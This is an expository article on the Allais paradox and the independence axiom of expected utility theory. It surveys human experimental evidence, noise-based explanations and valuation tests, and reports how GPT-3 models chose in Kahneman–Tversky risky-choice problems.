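# The Allais paradox in language models: do their risky choices violate the independence axiom?

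## The independence axiom and how Allais choices violate it

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers contradict expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 and published it in 1953 with prizes in francs, though the usual modern version uses dollars. Each choice is between a safer option, A, and a riskier one, B.

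| Pair | Option | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure pair | 1A | $1 million for certain | $1.00 million |
| Sure pair | 1B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1.39 million |
| Scaled-down pair | 2A | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | $0.11 million |
| Scaled-down pair | 2B | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | $0.50 million |

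The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each prize weighted by its probability: for 1B, 0.89 × $1 million plus 0.10 × $5 million. The riskier option has the higher expected value in both pairs, yet many people choose 1A in the first and 2B in the second. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) explained in *Foundations of Statistics* that people do not think the chance of a very large fortune makes up for even a small risk of missing a large one. In the scaled-down second pair, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so they prefer the bigger prize.

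Researchers have since given the same choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether the models answer as people do. Interpreting those experiments requires knowing exactly which pairs of answers are inconsistent and which principle they violate.

### The axiom

Neither choice is strange on its own. Someone who gives up $390,000 of expected value for a sure million is risk-averse, which expected utility theory allows. The theory assigns each prize a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If each additional million adds less utility than the one before, a sure million can be worth more than a gamble with a higher average payoff.

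What the theory does not have room for is a certain kind of reversal between choices. The independence axiom is the condition that excludes it. In words: if a person prefers gamble L to gamble M, then that person also prefers L mixed with some third gamble N to M mixed with N in the same proportion. In symbols, for any gambles L, M and N and any probability α above 0 and below 1,

L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N,

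where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The mixture αL + (1 − α)N is a two-stage gamble that leads to L with probability α and to N otherwise. N is there whichever mixture the person picks, and the idea is that it should therefore make no difference to the choice.

The axiom is important because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) uses a version with three conditions on a person's preferences over gambles: the person can rank any two gambles, without cycles; the ranking has no sudden jumps (continuity); and it satisfies independence. Preferences meet all three conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

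The ranking and continuity axioms are enough to give each gamble a score. The independence axiom requires that score to be a probability-weighted average of the prizes' values, so a percentage point of probability adds the same amount to the score wherever it falls. Moving one point from "nothing" to "$1 million" adds as much when it raises the chance of winning from 10% to 11% as when it raises it from 99% to 100%. (In the triangular diagram that economists use for gambles over three prizes, this makes the indifference lines straight and parallel.) Allais's gambles test whether choices fit this pattern.

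### The contradiction

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A and choosing 2B then amount to two inequalities:

1A over 1B: u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

2B over 2A: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The second line is the first with the inequality reversed. No values of u(0), u(1) and u(5) satisfy both, so no degree of risk aversion can explain the pair of answers.

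That is a contradiction with expected utility as a whole. To see that independence is the condition at fault, cut each gamble into an 11% part and an 89% part. Let Q be a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) has it, all four options are mixtures:

| Option | 11% part | 89% part |
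|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | Q | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | Q | nothing |

Within each pair, the 89% part is the same for both options. Under independence, this part should not affect the choice, so both pairs reduce to a choice between $1 million and Q. Someone who chooses the $1 million in one pair should therefore choose it in the other.

Splitting the gambles into an 11% part and an 89% part also assumes that a person treats a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same. Nobody who reads "$1 million for certain" sees those two parts in it. Mongin points out that the experiments cannot logically distinguish a failure of this assumption from a failure of independence. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly because alternative theories are easier to build that way. This convention is reasonable, but any claim that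 choices violate independence still depends on the assumption.

### Three effects under one name

Allais's four gambles are an example of the common-consequence effect. Both options in a pair offer the same prize with some probability (here 89%). When the experimenter replaces that shared prize with a worse one, people switch from the safer option to the riskier one.

A related reversal, the common-ratio effect, arises when the experimenter multiplies all the winning probabilities by the same factor. Allais gave an example, but the best-known one comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Their subjects chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. With u(0) set to zero, choosing the sure $3,000 in the first pair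 means that u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). Choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second means that 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000). Again, the two inequalities cannot both hold. In the axiom's terms, each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing.

The certainty effect is a proposed explanation for the other two effects, which are patterns in choices with an algebraic form that an experimenter can vary. The idea is that people give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain and not merely likely. Mongin rightly complains that Kahneman and Tversky never defined the certainty effect tightly enough to vary it in the same systematic way. In Allais's own problem the certainty effect and the pattern coincide because 1A is a sure thing, but in other problems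 one can occur without the other.

The clearest case is one that the French engineer Georges Morlat presented at the Paris conference on risk in May 1952, before Allais had published anything. One option carries a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs. The alternative carries a 2% chance of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of a million. Morlat then moved 48 percentage points from the 1,000 francs to the guillotine in both options, which raised the risks of death to 49% and 50%. Many of the people he asked chose the safer option at first and the chance of a million after the change. This is a common-consequence reversal in which no outcome is certain, although a 1% risk of death is close enough to safety that something like the certainty effect could be at work.

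Option 1A is the only one of Allais's four gambles that is certain and also the only one that cannot pay nothing. A person might choose it because they like certainty or because they dislike getting nothing, and the four gambles alone cannot separate these motives.

### What a consistent pair of answers shows

Two pairs with two options each leave four possible combinations of answers.

| Pattern | Sure pair | Scaled-down pair | Compatible with independence? |
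|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-safe | 1A | 2A | Yes |
| Risky-risky | 1B | 2B | Yes |
| Safe-risky (the Allais pattern) | 1A | 2B | No |
| Risky-safe (the reversed pattern) | 1B | 2A | No |

The reversed pattern contradicts expected utility as much as the Allais pattern does, because both inequalities above change direction. Most human violations are in the safe-risky direction. This asymmetry is the reason to treat the Allais pattern as a fact about preferences, since careless answering alone would be less likely to favour one direction.

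Choosing the safe option in both pairs and choosing the risky option in both pairs each satisfy the independence axiom, but they reflect very different attitudes to risk. Someone who maximises expected value takes 1B and 2B, and so does a moderately cautious person. For example, a person with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook form of risk aversion, would gain 3.04 units of utility from $1 million and 4.62 from $5 million. Their expected utility gain is therefore 3.17 from 1B and 3.04 from 1A, and 0.46 from 2B and 0.33 from 2A.

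If the same person is much more cautious, with a utility of minus one divided by wealth (in millions), winning $1 million adds 19.05 to their utility and winning $5 million adds 19.80. The extra $4 million adds so little that they prefer the safe option in both choices. In general, with u(0) set to 0, an expected-utility chooser answers risky-risky if u(5) is more than 1.1 times u(1), and safe-safe if it is less.

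Passing the Allais test shows only that the two choices are consistent with the independence axiom, not whether the chooser likes or fears risk. The choices can be consistent by accident, since someone who always picks the first option on the page also passes if both safer options come first.

### How probability weights produce the human pattern

Prospect theory is the most widely used formula for describing answers that do not fit expected utility. In its later version (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), people value gains and losses from a reference point, and losses count more than gains. The Allais gambles contain no losses, so the theory explains the answers with its other main component, a weighting function w that distorts probabilities. This function satisfies w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1 but need not be linear.

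The calculation goes upward through the prizes. First comes the value of $1 million, multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting at least that much. Then comes the extra value of $5 million over $1 million, multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting the larger prize. With v(0) = 0, option 1B is worth

w(0.99)v(1) + w(0.10)[v(5) − v(1)],

while 1A is worth v(1), 2A is worth w(0.11)v(1) and 2B is worth w(0.10)v(5). A little rearranging shows that a person chooses 1A and 2B exactly when

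[1 − w(0.99)]v(1) > w(0.10)[v(5) − v(1)] > [w(0.11) − w(0.10)]v(1).

The middle term can lie between the other two only if 1 − w(0.99) is larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). The step from 99% to certainty must therefore carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, although each is one percentage point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this condition, which expresses the certainty effect numerically. With undistorted probabilities, both steps equal 0.01, so the condition fails.

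A simple example is w(p) = p², which gives the step from 99% to 100% a weight of 0.0199 and the step from 10% to 11% a weight of 0.0021. With this curve, the logarithmic chooser with $50,000 values option 1A at 3.04 and 1B at 3.00, but 2B at 0.046 and 2A at 0.037. This person took the risky option in both choices under expected utility, but now chooses 1A and 2B, the Allais pattern, with the same utilities.

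The same curve does not produce the common-ratio effect. For Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, the effect requires w(0.20)/w(0.25) to exceed w(0.80), but with p² both sides equal 0.64. The curves of prospect theory, which overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, meet the conditions for both effects. A chooser can therefore show one effect without the other, so a test for one cannot replace a test for the other.

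### Whether a violation is a mistake

On Mongin's reading of the proceedings, the two sides at the Paris conference disagreed about whether a rational person has to obey expected utility theory. Almost everyone there already accepted that ordinary people stray from the theory, so Allais did not put forward his gambles to prove this. Even the economist Paul Samuelson, a leading defender of the theory, called it "rather insignificant" as a description of real behaviour.

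Most people find Samuelson's argument for independence the natural one. Suppose a person prefers L to M and must choose between a mixture of L and N and a mixture of M and N with the same odds. If chance leads to N, the person gets N whichever mixture they chose. Otherwise they get L or M, and they prefer L, so the mixture with L is better. Allais replied that Samuelson was judging the gamble after part of the uncertainty had been resolved, while the person has to choose before. He argued that the person then considers all the possible prizes together, so an 11% chance of a million means something different when the other 89% also pays a million than when it pays nothing.

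Savage's defence is more famous because he had first fallen into the trap himself. When Allais presented the gambles to him, he immediately preferred 1A and 2B. He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. With the prizes used here, in millions of dollars, the layout is this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
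| 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the draw falls on tickets 12 to 100, the choice makes no difference in either pair, and if it falls on tickets 1 to 11, the two pairs are identical. Savage therefore asked himself only whether he would give up an outright gift for ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He would not, so he switched from 2B to 2A. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt the pull of his first answers. He compared his error to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to the price of a new car because the difference looks trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

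In 1972 the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen found a gap in the ticket argument: nothing in Allais's problem fixes which tickets win. If the ten $5 million tickets of 2B are numbered 91 to 100, every probability stays the same, but the two pairs no longer match when the shared tickets are removed. The table therefore doesn't settle the matter without an extra premise, that the layout of the tickets doesn't affect a gamble's worth. Most people would grant that premise, probably including Allais, since he thought that a rational person goes by the objective probabilities. But someone who accepts it can still refuse to judge a gamble one ticket at a time, as Allais did.

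Savage held that a person who keeps the Allais choices after careful thought must give up or modify the principle. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested how people respond to such reflection. They showed subjects a written argument against their first answers and let them choose again, and 17 of 29 ended with the Allais pattern. In a companion experiment, other subjects rated the arguments before choosing. They rated the arguments for independence more highly but still leaned towards the Allais choices.

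The modern case for the axiom tries to show that violators lose money, rather than relying on intuitions about single gambles. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) makes such an argument against the Allais choices. In a numerical version, a coin toss gives the chooser 2A on heads and 1B on tails. After the toss, a dealer offers to exchange 2A for 2B, or 1B for 1A, at a price of $10. Somebody with firm Allais preferences accepts whichever way the coin lands. Calculated before the toss, the chooser's overall prospects without the trades are a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. With the trades, the prospects are the same, except that the chooser pays $10.

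The chooser can foresee this, so when the dealer offers before the toss to cancel the later offers for $5, the chooser pays. The chooser ends up with the original coin toss minus $5, but could have had it for free by turning down every offer.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, in which the chooser resolves to refuse all offers and sticks to it. At the moment of the exchange, the chooser prefers 2B to 2A, all things considered, so keeping the resolution means acting against that preference. If the chooser changes preferences to keep the resolution, then the original preferences were the problem.

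The reply depends on what Gustafsson calls separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at some point depends only on what can still happen from then on. Mark Machina denied principles of this kind in 1989, holding that people may reasonably let a risk they have already faced affect their later choices. Anyone who agrees with Allais that the parts of a gamble belong together is likely to side with Machina, because separability plays much the same role over time as independence does within a single gamble. The money pump makes the Allais choices harder to defend, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who had thought them through and still wanted them.

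The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the most developed defence of such a person. Her formula in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) has the same form as the one with probability weights, but she offers it as a theory of rational choice and not as a description of human error. She adds a risk function r to the utilities and probabilities, which sets how much a benefit counts when the person gets it in only some of the possible cases. One of her examples compares a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility with a risky start-up whose expected utility is 4.01. For a person with r(p) = p², the same curve that produced the Allais pattern above, the start-up is worth only 3.10, so the stable job is the better choice. Buchak claims that this person has consistent values and reasons consistently towards them. She also claims that people may reasonably differ on how far to trade a better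 worst case against a better best case, and that expected utility theory imposes one answer.

Some defenders of expected utility accept the Allais choices but redescribe the prizes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome than getting nothing in a lottery that would probably have paid nothing anyway. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the choices no longer contradict expected utility. But without limits, redescription can make any choices fit the theory. Savage, discussing a different setting, warned that strained reinterpretations save the theory only by making it empty. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only where a rational person may care about the difference. Whether a rational person may care about having passed up a sure million, however, is close to what Allais and Savage disagreed about.

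## How often people show the effect, and how random choice can imitate it

To judge whether a language model's answers are human-like, we need to know how often people give the same ones. The best-known human figures come from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prizes were in Israeli pounds. In the first choice of their common-consequence problem, 82% of 72 subjects took a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Kahneman and Tversky then removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% took the chance of 2,500. In their common-ratio problem, 80% of 95 subjects preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

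These percentages describe each choice separately, so they don't show exactly how many people followed the Allais pattern. For the common-ratio problem the share must lie between 45% and 65%, and nobody can narrow it further because the raw data are lost. For the common-consequence problem Kahneman and Tversky reported 61%, which can't be quite right, because if 82% made one of the two choices in the pattern and 83% made the other, at least 65% must have made both. The economists who later reconstructed the counts got minus three people for the reversed pattern, and suspected rounding or a reporting error.

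### What hundreds of later experiments found

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) collected the choices of nearly 9,000 people from 81 versions of the common-consequence problem. For each version, they tested whether more people showed the Allais pattern or its reverse. The Allais pattern was clearly more common in 38 versions (47%), the reverse in 16 (20%), and neither in 27 (33%). They concluded that the paradox is "by no means a robust behavioral regularity".

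How often people show the effect varies widely between experiments, even those run by the same researchers. John Conlisk (1989) gave some subjects Allais's gambles as plain lists of prizes and odds, and gave others the same gambles broken into three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) gave the problem to a representative sample of the Dutch public and to students, with either hypothetical prizes in the millions or small cash prizes. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016) used small real prizes and different odds.

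| Experiment | Top prize in 2010 dollars | Allais pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, plain lists of odds | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three steps | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | $28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | $28, real | 6.8% | 1.4% |
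| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | $23, real | 3.2% | 56.2% |

When experiments used the textbook problem, with hypothetical prizes of one and five million and the odds stated plainly, the share of subjects who showed the Allais pattern ranged from 29% in one experiment to 63% in another. That range is the fairest human comparison for a language model given the textbook problem, since the model's prizes are hypothetical too. It is wide enough to include both a model that gives the Allais pattern in a third of its answers and one that gives it in 60%.

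Blavatskyy and colleagues also estimated the effect of each design feature with the others held fixed, using the 83 experiments in a manuscript version of the review. Presenting the gambles as plain lotteries, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raised the chance of the Allais pattern by about 13 percentage points. The pattern also became more likely as the middle prize moved closer to the top prize, and as the prizes grew. With hypothetical prizes, people showed the Allais pattern about three times as often as the reversed one. With real prizes, the reversed pattern was slightly more common, although real prizes are nearly always small, and the largest in the collection was about $1,700.

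The reversed pattern comes mostly from the odds. In Allais's problem, moving from the safe option to the risky one takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and one to "nothing", so the chances of winning in the scaled-down pair, 11% and 10%, are nearly equal. If the experimenter splits the points evenly, say 20 to each side, the scaled-down pair offers a 40% or a 20% chance of winning. These chances are clearly different, and more people keep to the safer option. Nearly all the experiments at the bottom of the review's list, where the reversed pattern dominates, have an even or almost even split.

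The companion review, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), covers 143 designs and 14,909 people. The effect appeared in 85 designs (59%), was absent in 43 (30%) and reversed in 15 (10%). It is therefore somewhat more robust than the effect in Allais's own problem, but it also depends on the experiment's design. The strongest influence is the number by which the probabilities are divided. The median design divides them by four, and dividing by a hundred, as Allais did, raises the chance of the Allais pattern by about 13 percentage points. Stating the gambles as plain lotteries raises it by 21 points. As before, the pattern is more common when the middle prize is close to the top one.

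The two reviews found opposite patterns for money. Larger real prizes were associated with more Allais answers in the common-consequence experiments and fewer in the common-ratio experiments. The common-ratio result is shaky, because it loses statistical significance after allowing for similarities between experiments in the same country. Blavatskyy and colleagues also point out that all these totals depend on which designs researchers favored.

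Allais's four gambles cannot separate a liking for certainty from a dislike of getting nothing. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) tried to separate the two in the laboratory. They found support for the dislike of getting nothing, which they call the zero effect, and weak to non-existent evidence for a certainty effect.

### How noise produces the common-ratio effect

Researchers who count patterns treat each answer as a sign of what the person prefers. But people often answer the same question differently when asked it twice within a short time, and so do language models, which normally pick their words with some randomness. In the common-ratio problem, the resulting mistakes need not fall equally in both directions and cancel out.

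Suppose a person has perfectly ordinary expected-utility preferences but makes more errors when two options are close in value. A common way to write this down is the logistic rule

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the expected utility of the safe option minus that of the risky one, multiplied by a constant that says how precise the person is. When g is 0 the person picks at random, and when g is large the person almost always takes the better option. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, with the utility of nothing at zero, dividing the winning probabilities by four also divides this gap by four, from u(3,000) − 0.80u(4,000) to 0.25u(3,000) − 0.20u(4,000). Nothing about the preference has changed. The two options are simply closer together, because both are now mostly a chance of nothing.

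Suppose g is 1.5 in the sure pair, so the person takes the safe option 82% of the time. In the scaled-down pair g is 0.375, and the safe option's share falls to 59%. If the errors in the two pairs are independent, the Allais pattern appears in 0.82 × 0.41, or 33%, of all pairs of answers, and the reversed pattern in 0.18 × 0.59, or 11%. An experimenter would see about three Allais patterns for each reversed one and report a common-ratio effect, even though this person prefers the safe option in both pairs and those preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

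The same arithmetic gives the opposite result if the person prefers the risky option by the same margin. The safe share then rises from 18% to 41%, and the reversed pattern appears three times as often as the Allais pattern. But experimenters have tended to pick gambles where most people prefer the sure thing, so this kind of noise mostly pushes published results towards the Allais pattern.

Random choice is less able to imitate the effect in Allais's own problem. Replacing a shared prize takes the same amount of utility from both options, so the gap between them doesn't change. A logistic chooser who picks the safe option 82% of the time in the sure pair therefore does the same in the scaled-down pair. This chooser still contradicts the independence axiom in 30% of pairs, so a raw count of violations is weak evidence against the axiom. But the violations divide evenly, 15% in each direction,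 so a lopsided result in a common-consequence experiment needs another explanation. Noise could still produce one if a sure payment is easier to judge than a gamble, because people would then make fewer errors in the sure pair.

### The weak test and the strong test

How much of the published effect remains depends on how it is defined. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares two definitions.

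- On the weak test, expected utility requires the share choosing the safe option to be the same in both pairs. If the share falls in the scaled-down pair, the group shows the common-ratio effect.
- On the strong test, expected utility requires only that the majority stays on the same side. The group shows the effect if most choose the safe option in the sure pair and most choose the risky one in the scaled-down pair.

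The logistic chooser, which picks the safe option 82% and then 59% of the time, shows the effect only on the weak test, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, at 80% and then 35%, show it on both. Random errors are less likely to imitate the effect on the strong test because dividing a utility gap by four makes it smaller but can't change its sign. A chooser who favours the safe option in one pair therefore still favours it in the other, so long as errors are equally likely in either direction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove this for a wide family of models of random choice.

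They also argue that the weak test is less faulty than its critics suppose. Its bias arises under a model of noise that adds a random amount to the value of each gamble as a whole. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's (2006) model, a person's taste for money varies from moment to moment, but at each moment the person strictly maximises expected utility. Dividing the probabilities by four then doesn't change the share choosing the safe option, so the weak test is sound. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this model, partly because added noise can make a chooser take a gamble that is worse in every respect. That reason is persuasive as a principle about what expected utility means, but less so as a description of people, who do sometimes take such gambles.

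Applied to the 143 common-ratio designs, the definitions give quite different totals.

| Criterion | Designs showing the effect | Designs showing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test: the safe share falls | 79% | not given |
| Allais answers significantly outnumber reversed ones | 59% | 10% |
| Strong test: the majority switches | 41% | 7% |

The 41% is hard to dismiss as simple noise, but it doesn't prove a violation either, because a group's majority can switch without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose two-thirds of a group truly prefer the safe option in both pairs, and always choose it in the sure pair but toss a coin in the scaled-down pair. If the other third always takes the risky option, the safe share drops from two-thirds to one-third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test generous enough to allow for every such case would count nearly any choices as consistent with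 the axiom. They simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory and therefore violates the independence axiom. The generous test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, and the strong test detected it in 9,727.

This objection is much weaker when there is only one chooser. An experimenter can ask one language model the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations, and the majority answer is then a fair measure of which option that model leans toward.

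### Asking for a price instead of a choice

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem of noise by asking for valuations instead of choices. The experimenter offers one gamble and asks what prize would make another equally good. With the numbers used above, the experimenter would ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what amount, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer m to both questions, because both reduce to u(m) = 0.80u(4,000). Somebody with a real common-ratio preference names a larger amount in the second. Errors will still make the answers vary, but there is no small difference in value between two gambles for them to outweigh.

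McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants. Individuals differed a good deal, and those whose valuations leaned towards the effect were also more likely to show it when choosing between gambles, which suggests that the valuations measured real differences in preference. The researchers also used the same participants' ordinary paired choices to show how noise can create the effect in people who have no such preference.

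Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise distorts valuations too. Take a person whose utility is the square root of the prize and who is equally likely to overstate or understate utility by 3 units. Without errors, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,560 to this person. With errors, the person names a sure amount of either 2,873 or 2,265, an average of 2,569. In the scaled-down question, the person has to divide by 25% to find the amount, which multiplies the error by four, so the answers are 3,918 or 1,490, an average of 2,704. The average rises although the preference is the same, because converting utility back into money stretches upward errors more than downward ones. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, if the size of the errors can differ freely between the two questions, expected utility is compatible with any pair of average valuations.

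The objection is right, and McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged that averages can mislead. But the error in the example creates an apparent common-ratio effect, and they did not find one, so equal errors in both questions can't have hidden a real preference from them. The example also doesn't affect the other way of reading valuations, which is to count how often the second answer is larger than the first. With independent errors that happens half the time, as it should. For the objection to explain the null result, the errors would have to be larger in the first question or linked between the two in a way that hides the effect. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

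A more convincing explanation for the disagreement is that the two sides used different gambles. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the paired choices in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment, the majority switched in the Allais direction in 10% of cases and in the reverse direction in another 10%. Earlier researchers had kept the sure prize between 75% and 100% of the gamble's expected value (94% in Kahneman and Tversky's version), while McGranaghan and colleagues went well outside that range. To see how much this matters, Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect-theory chooser, which violates independence by construction, on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It reversed its choice in only 383 of them, all with a sure prize between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. Outside that range, one option was so much better that no plausible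 distortion of the probabilities could change the choice.

An experiment with arbitrarily chosen gambles will rarely detect the effect, even in someone prone to it, and one with carefully chosen gambles will make the effect look more general than it is. This also applies to language models. If a model never reverses its preference when the gambles have very different expected values, that is very weak evidence that it isn't prone to the effect.

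A follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), mapped both effects over many combinations of prizes and odds and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains. A Caltech summary of an earlier version reported small but statistically significant common-ratio preferences and systematically reversed common-consequence preferences. If this holds up, people show the Allais pattern in the common-consequence problem mainly near Allais's own numbers, and something like its opposite over much of the remaining range. That would fit the 16 reversed designs in the 2022 review.

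### Independence is not the axiom people break most

All these experiments assume that people rank gambles consistently and wouldn't knowingly take a worse one. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested those assumptions along with independence. In each of 50 decisions, a subject divided a budget among three securities whose prices changed from one decision to the next. Each security paid out in a different one of three equally likely states. Buying more of an expensive security than of a cheaper one is a mistake, because swapping the two quantities would give the same odds for less money.

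The scores measure how far a subject's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions in their choices disappeared. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and a score of 0.95 means the subject wasted up to 5% of the money. Each subject got three scores, based on increasingly strict standards.

| Standard | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some consistent ranking (ordering) | 63.1% |
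| A consistent ranking that never favours a plainly worse gamble (ordering and monotonicity) | 28.0% |
| Expected utility, which adds independence | 16.1% |

For 85.1% of subjects, the departure from ordering and monotonicity was larger than the further departure from expected utility, which also requires independence. No subject satisfied even ordering and monotonicity perfectly. Researchers who test only for Allais reversals can therefore mistake general inconsistency for a specific attitude to certainty. They can avoid this by checking whether the same person or model also chooses gambles that are worse in every respect.

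This comparison is limited because the three states in Dembo and colleagues' study each had a probability of one-third, so subjects never had to weigh 10% against 11%, or 99% against certainty. Allais built his problem around those comparisons, and departures from independence may well be larger in his problem than in a portfolio choice with equally likely states.

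## GPT-3 and GPT-3.5: a preference for certainty and a reversed Allais pattern

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran psychology experiments on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The experiments included the choices from which Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory, and GPT-3 leaned slightly towards the human pattern in some of these. Later that year, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, tested text-davinci-003, a newer model from the same family, on the Allais problem. That model violated independence in the opposite direction from people.

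### Reading a choice from the next word

Given a text, GPT-3 computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Binz and Schulz wrote each problem as a question with two options, F and J, and ended the text just before the letter of the answer. They took the probability of F as the model's probability of choosing option F, so they did not have to estimate it by asking the question hundreds of times.

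A setting called temperature determines how the probability turns into answers. With two possible letters, a temperature of T divides the log-odds, ln[P(F)/P(J)], by T. At temperature 1 the model picks F with its original probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the likelier letter. Binz and Schulz used temperature 1 for the Kahneman–Tversky problems.

They then compared the two choices in each linked pair with a log-odds ratio:

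ln[P₂/(1 − P₂)] − ln[P₁/(1 − P₁)],

where, for an Allais test, P₁ is the probability of the riskier option in the sure pair and P₂ the same probability in the scaled-down pair. A positive number means a shift in the human direction. F was the riskier option in every problem, so a liking for the letter J would look like caution. But if that liking adds the same amount to the log-odds in both choices, it cancels out. Binz and Schulz also counterbalanced the order of the options.

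### What GPT-3 chose

A test of this kind means little if the model cannot choose sensibly between gambles, so Binz and Schulz gave four sizes of GPT-3 more than 13,000 such choices. They measured regret, the expected payoff lost by not choosing the better option. Only the largest model, Davinci, did better than chance, and it did worse than people.

Davinci showed three of the six Kahneman and Tversky effects it was tested for. These were a framing effect (different answers when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses), an overweighting bias (giving more weight to a difference between two small probabilities than to an equal difference between larger ones) and a certainty effect. It did not show the reflection effect (a switch in risk attitude between gains and losses) or the isolation effect (which concerns gambles in stages), and it did not give more weight to differences between small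 sums than between large ones.

Binz and Schulz define the certainty effect as preferring guaranteed outcomes to risky ones "even when they have slightly lower expected values". But expected utility theory allows that preference as ordinary risk aversion, so the evidence against independence has to come from the linked pairs. Binz and Schulz (2022) list the probabilities in the appendix to their preprint. The table shows three of these pairs beside the percentages from Kahneman and Tversky's subjects.

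| Linked choices | GPT-3 takes the riskier option, first choice | GPT-3, second choice | People, first choice | People, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence: $2,400 for certain against a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 66% chance of $2,400; then both without the shared 66% | 20% | 39% | 18% | 83% |
| Common ratio: $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000; then both chances divided by 4 | 28% | 22% | 20% | 65% |
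| Common ratio without a sure thing: 90% chance of $3,000 against 45% chance of $6,000; then both chances divided by 450 | 6% | 49% | 14% | 73% |

In the common-consequence problem, GPT-3 shifted in the same direction as people, with a log-odds ratio of 0.89 against their 3.10. In the standard common-ratio problem, it shifted slightly the other way (−0.30), giving the safer option slightly more probability when that option was no longer certain. A preference for certainty predicts the opposite. A preference for the safer option fits these results better, since GPT-3 gave the riskier option less than half the probability in eight of the ten problems about gains.

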